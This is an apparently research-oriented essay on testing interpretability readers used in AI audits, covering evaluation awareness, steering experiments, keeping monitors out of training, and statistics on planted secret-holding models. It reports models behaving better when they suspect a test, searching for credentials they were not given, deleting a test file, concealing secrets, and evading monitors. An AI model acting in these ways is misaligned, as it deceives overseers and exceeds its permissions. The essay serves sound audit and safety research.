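This test assumes that the rewriting changed only how much the prompt resembled a test. But the new chemistry message also lost its lettered answer options and its exam-like wording, so a reader that detected only layout would pass too. The grader even counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness. An auditor can separate the two explanations by varying layout and purpose independently:

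| Prompt | Reading if it follows purpose | Reading if it follows layout |
|---|---|---|
| Exam layout, used as a test | High | High |
| Exam layout, a student's real homework | Low | High |
| Chat layout, used as a test | High | Low |
| Chat layout, a real request | Low | Low |

Only the middle two rows distinguish the explanations, so agreement between readers is most informative there. The prompts in those rows need some other clue to their purpose, such as a system prompt that describes a homework service. Without one, the model can't infer the purpose, and a wrong reading wouldn't be evidence that the reader is inaccurate.

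Such tests are still needed for newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that it did not always put either into words.

### Changing the activations and watching the reader

Researchers can also change the activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 with vectors built from prompts that announced a test and matching prompts that did not. The NLA's readings rose when they steered towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away. This happened on all six evaluations they tried, including ones where the model never mentioned a test.

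The result is too regular to be luck, but the NLA may simply have detected the vectors the researchers added, since they added them at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. A probe with a direction similar to those vectors would pass for the same reason. Both methods would then be detecting the added vector, which might not match how the model represents a test it has recognised on its own.

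### Changing the activations and watching the behaviour

Predicting behaviour is a harder test, because the later layers have to respond to the change. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

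The researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the NLA's reconstructor, R, and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

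This method depends on the reconstructor using words in their ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse. However, the edit contained the word "mouse", so the vector could have made that word more likely in any context, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme.

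Their second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt stated a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the rule, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanations at the last token of the rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered at that token with the average difference from five explanations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector.

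The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the result is good evidence that a representation of the reward influenced the choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. The random vector is also a weak comparison, and a vector made by editing an unrelated word in the same explanations would be better because it would differ only in the change in meaning. The prompt stated the reward openly, so the experiment doesn't test whether the NLA can reveal something an auditor couldn't read in the prompt.

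A failed intervention doesn't necessarily mean the reading was wrong, because the auditor may have intervened at the wrong layer. In the rhyme experiment, replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer at which earlier research had found the model's planning.

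### Inhibiting evaluation awareness

Anthropic used steering to check whether evaluation awareness affected Claude Mythos Preview's safety test results. It built three vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts describing an agent. The first pair differed in whether the agent recognised a test, the second in whether anyone monitored its outputs, and the third in whether it behaved differently when observed. Anthropic steered against each vector at about the largest strength that didn't noticeably degrade the model's output. As a control, it used vectors built from sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

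Steering against the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The largest effect was on cooperation with misuse. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still behaved badly less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the size of the effect may be different in the final version.

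The simplest interpretation is that the model behaves somewhat better when it suspects a test. Anthropic had found a similar effect in its audit of Opus 4.6 and suggested that wondering about a test may instead be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also wonder about tests when talking to real users, and its test results would be a fair guide to its behaviour. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be hard to test.

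Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' data provide a partial test. Their comparison transcripts from real use included conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks. The NLA seldom indicated evaluation awareness in the real-use transcripts, which is evidence against the second explanation, although the NLA could have missed it. Inhibiting the vectors on the flagged conversations would be a more direct test. If the model became more cooperative there too, the vectors would probably affect its recognition of misuse as well as its awareness of tests.

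Correlational and interventional evidence from Mythos Preview also differ. Some kinds of audit scenario produced especially high rates of unspoken awareness, yet Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in them. This doesn't show that awareness had no effect, because scenarios differ in many other ways, and some of those differences could offset an effect that appears when only the activations change.

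For destructive actions, the correlations and the interventions did agree. Representations of positive emotion were more active than usual before such actions, and steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. This agreement is stronger evidence of a link between the representations and the actions than finding the same correlation with two methods of reading the representations would be.

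Interventions can still mislead if a researcher tries only one strength. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for credentials that it hadn't been given, and a feature labelled as unsafe and risky code was active. Steering against the feature reduced the searching, as its label would suggest, because the model tried ordinary means instead. But moderately strong steering towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model recognised the danger and refused. In other settings, weak steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths in both directions, and check why the behaviour changed as well as how often.

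Audits often need causal evidence even when they only seem to describe a belief. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a finding that a model saw its workaround for a permission restriction as legitimate. This finding is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it seen the workaround as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, but acknowledge that it is often difficult to change only the suspected cause.

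### Keeping readers out of training

Changing a prompt or an activation can't reveal whether a developer trained or selected the model to pass the tests used to read its concepts. A test that wasn't used in training or selection is more useful, but only as long as the developer doesn't keep trying new versions of the model until one passes.

Suppose a developer produces 50 versions of a model, all harmful, and two readers each miss the harmful concept in 10% of versions, independently. At least one version will almost certainly pass reader A. If the developer applies reader B only to the first version that passes A, and stops if B detects the concept, the chance of approving a harmful model is about 10%. If it instead keeps testing versions until one passes both readers, the chance rises to about 40%, because each version has a 1% chance of passing both.

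Anthropic's 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview describes a procedure meant to prevent this. It compares the procedure to the three-way split of data in machine learning, where developers train a system on one set, tune it on a second and reserve a third for the final test. Monitoring and audits serve as the final test. When they reveal a problem, Anthropic builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it and uses that evaluation to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source.

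Anthropic says it does not train directly against its audits or monitors. According to its system card, it never used SAE feature activity as a training signal, though it sometimes fixed problems that those features had revealed. Anthropic acknowledges that these tools therefore influence training indirectly, and says it tries to find the cause of a problem before changing anything. This is a reasonable compromise, since a developer would gain nothing from the tools if it ignored every problem they revealed. But each fix brings some information about what the tools detect into training, and outsiders would need a record of the fixes to judge how much.

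Developers can also break the separation by accident. Anthropic lists two exceptions to its policy of not training against monitors of a model's written reasoning or activations, and both involve written reasoning. First, filters with access to the reasoning screened some of the training data taken from earlier models. Second, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic thought this had plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it.

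OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its recent models. It found no clear damage to the usefulness of the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), for monitoring. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

These accidents suggest that an auditor should ask for training logs as well as a policy statement, though they involved text and so aren't evidence that any developer has spoiled a probe or an SAE. Anthropic also found that a text-based training monitor was less reliable against repeated attempts at concealment with feedback than against a single attempt. A held-out reader gives a model no feedback, but it should also differ in kind from the readers used in training, since evasion can carry over to similar monitors.

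### Tracing a reading to the training data

If a reading reflects something the model learned, the training data may contain its source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a source for the early versions of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue to Russian in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

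The researchers correctly suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess the user's native language from faint traces of it in the English text.

The researchers used the NLA to find an explanation, ruled out a simpler one by editing the prompt, and then found the specific fault that the NLA's explanation predicted, in files that nobody had connected with the behaviour. An auditor who traces a reading this way has to assume that the match isn't a coincidence, but a very large collection of text contains examples of almost anything. The auditor could check this by comparing languages. If the faulty examples caused the switching, they should be more common in the five languages the researchers studied than in languages the model never switched to. Repairing the examples and retraining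 the model would test the cause directly, but it would be much more expensive.

In a second case, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that an answer was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48. Before using the NLA, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers. The NLA then helped them trace the behaviour to its source in the training data.

Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training data for key phrases and commands, and connected some of the model's unwanted actions to data that had reinforced similar behaviour. It had more trouble connecting the data to changes inside the model, partly because the same SAE feature could affect behaviour differently at different stages of training. Some of the unwanted behaviour was also present before post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model into an assistant.

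Searches can miss a real source for more ordinary reasons. In the reward-model audit, agents given all of the training data did worse than agents given only the first stage's data, because they mostly searched the later stages. Some sources would be nearly impossible to find. Anthropic's risk update lists harmful tendencies that might leave no visible sign in post-training data, including those that arise from many examples that each look harmless. It also lists the case of a model that deliberately produces harmless-looking data while it reasons about something else. Failing to find a source is therefore only weak evidence against a reading, even though finding one is good support for it.

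### Counting joint misses on planted models

All these tests concern a reading that someone already has. To learn how often all the readers miss a concept at once, an auditor needs models in which the concept was deliberately planted, so that it is known to be present. The auditor runs every reader on each of these models and counts the models in which none of them detects the concept.

If the true rate of joint misses is q, the chance of seeing none in n models is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

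(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 models, q is 0.095, so a perfect record is still compatible with a joint miss rate of nearly 10%. If a target model has a 10% prior risk of a harmful concept and three clean readings, with the false-alarm rate from the original Bayesian example, a joint miss rate of 10% gives

P(present | three clean) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.857) = 0.013

The record on 30 planted models thus supports lowering the risk only to about 1.3%. The table uses rounded bounds.

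| Planted models | Joint misses | Upper bound on the rate | Risk after three clean readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 0.39% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 0.13% |
| 390 | 0 | 0.77% | 0.10% |

An upper bound is more cautious than a best guess. If an auditor starts by treating every joint miss rate as equally likely and then tests 30 models without a joint miss, the expected rate is 1 in 32, or about 3%. That would lower the estimated risk to 0.40%. This estimate is reasonable if the starting assumption is, but someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model may prefer the bound.

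Thirty models are also too few to reliably detect a moderate common cause. With the 5% common cause from the earlier example, an auditor would have a 21% chance of seeing no joint miss in 30 models.

The calculation treats each planted model as a separate trial. If researchers make 30 models with three training recipes, and each recipe either defeats all the readers or doesn't, they have run only three trials, and the upper bound is 63%. Varying the base model, the type of secret and the way of planting it is therefore more informative than adding models from the same recipe.

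An auditor should also set the thresholds in advance, using models without the secret. The people who interpret the readings shouldn't know which secret they are looking for, because someone who knows that it is "moon" will read it into vague explanations. Some of the readings should come from copies without a planted secret, so that interpreters can't score well by reporting a secret every time.

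### Why planted models may be easier to read

Even a perfect record on several hundred planted models would apply to a new model only if things were hidden in similar ways in both, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Researchers often train a model to have a secret and to conceal it in separate steps. Anthropic's account of a model trained to exploit reward models says that such a model readily reveals by default that it aims for a high score. Its developers therefore trained it, in parallel, never to reveal the reasons for its behaviour. That parallel training might change little beyond what the model writes. In a model that learned to conceal as part of pursuing a goal, the secret and its concealment could be much more closely connected.

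Other experiments put the secret in the prompt. In one of Anthropic's tests, models received a password and an instruction never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, while an investigator tried to extract it. None of the models kept the password particularly well over a long conversation. Anthropic notes in its risk update that such tests may be unrealistically hard, because the secret is written in text that the model keeps processing. A goal that exists only in a model's weights could be easier for the model to keep out of its answers.

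Some planted models aren't meant to hide. In January 2026, Anthropic published a test in which its pre-deployment audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. Catching such models is a useful minimum standard for an audit, but it provides little evidence about whether different methods would all miss sabotage that a model hides.

Researchers would like to make planted models that arise more naturally, but this is difficult. Anthropic reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherently or subtly misaligned models. This is mildly reassuring about accidental deception, though Anthropic had little confidence that the result would apply to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the models it had studied. The difficulty also leaves auditors with few realistic examples to practise on.

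An auditor can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose that 300 planted models put the joint miss rate at 1%, but that there is a 10% chance that the results don't apply to the new model, in which case it would escape every reader:

q = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

Three clean readings would then leave a risk of 1.4%, slightly more than the bound 30 models would give if they were certain to be relevant. Testing thousands more of the same planted models would barely reduce this risk. The auditor would do better to look for planted models that differ more from one another, or to test the new model itself with prompt changes and steering.

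### Reporting disagreement

Audit reports often describe readings only when they help explain an episode, so it is hard to tell how often probes, dictionary features and self-report disagree. A report should give the number of cases examined and the results of every method the auditor applied, including results that showed no problem.

A comparison should also state the unit of counting. Two methods could appear to disagree only because one team counted turns and another counted conversations. In Mythos Preview's audits, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness, while about 29% of conversation branches and a majority of whole investigations had some unspoken awareness. Anthropic notes that some investigations ended with a debriefing that openly discussed evaluation, which may have raised the figure for investigations.

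Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of a question could shift the scores of the activation oracles they trained by about 10%. An auditor who reports that an oracle disagreed with a probe should therefore give the exact question and say whether other phrasings produced the same answer.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend separating what is visible in the transcript from what only a reader revealed. Applied to the episode in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file, a report might look like this:

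| Evidence | Result | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The prompt mentions reward, but the model never mentions grading | Remove the mention of reward and see whether the model still deletes the file |
| Verbalizer | Mentions of grading at about 10% of tokens | Measure the rate in runs where the model keeps the file |
| SAE | Features for rule-breaking, but none for a grader | Check whether any feature responds to open discussion of graders |

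If nobody has run these tests, the auditor can give a separate probability for each way of interpreting the disagreement. In the earlier example, the probability that the model represented a grader was 86% if the SAE had no suitable feature and 56% if it had one that usually worked. If the auditor reported only an average of about 70%, the people deciding on release wouldn't know that one easy test could show which figure to use.
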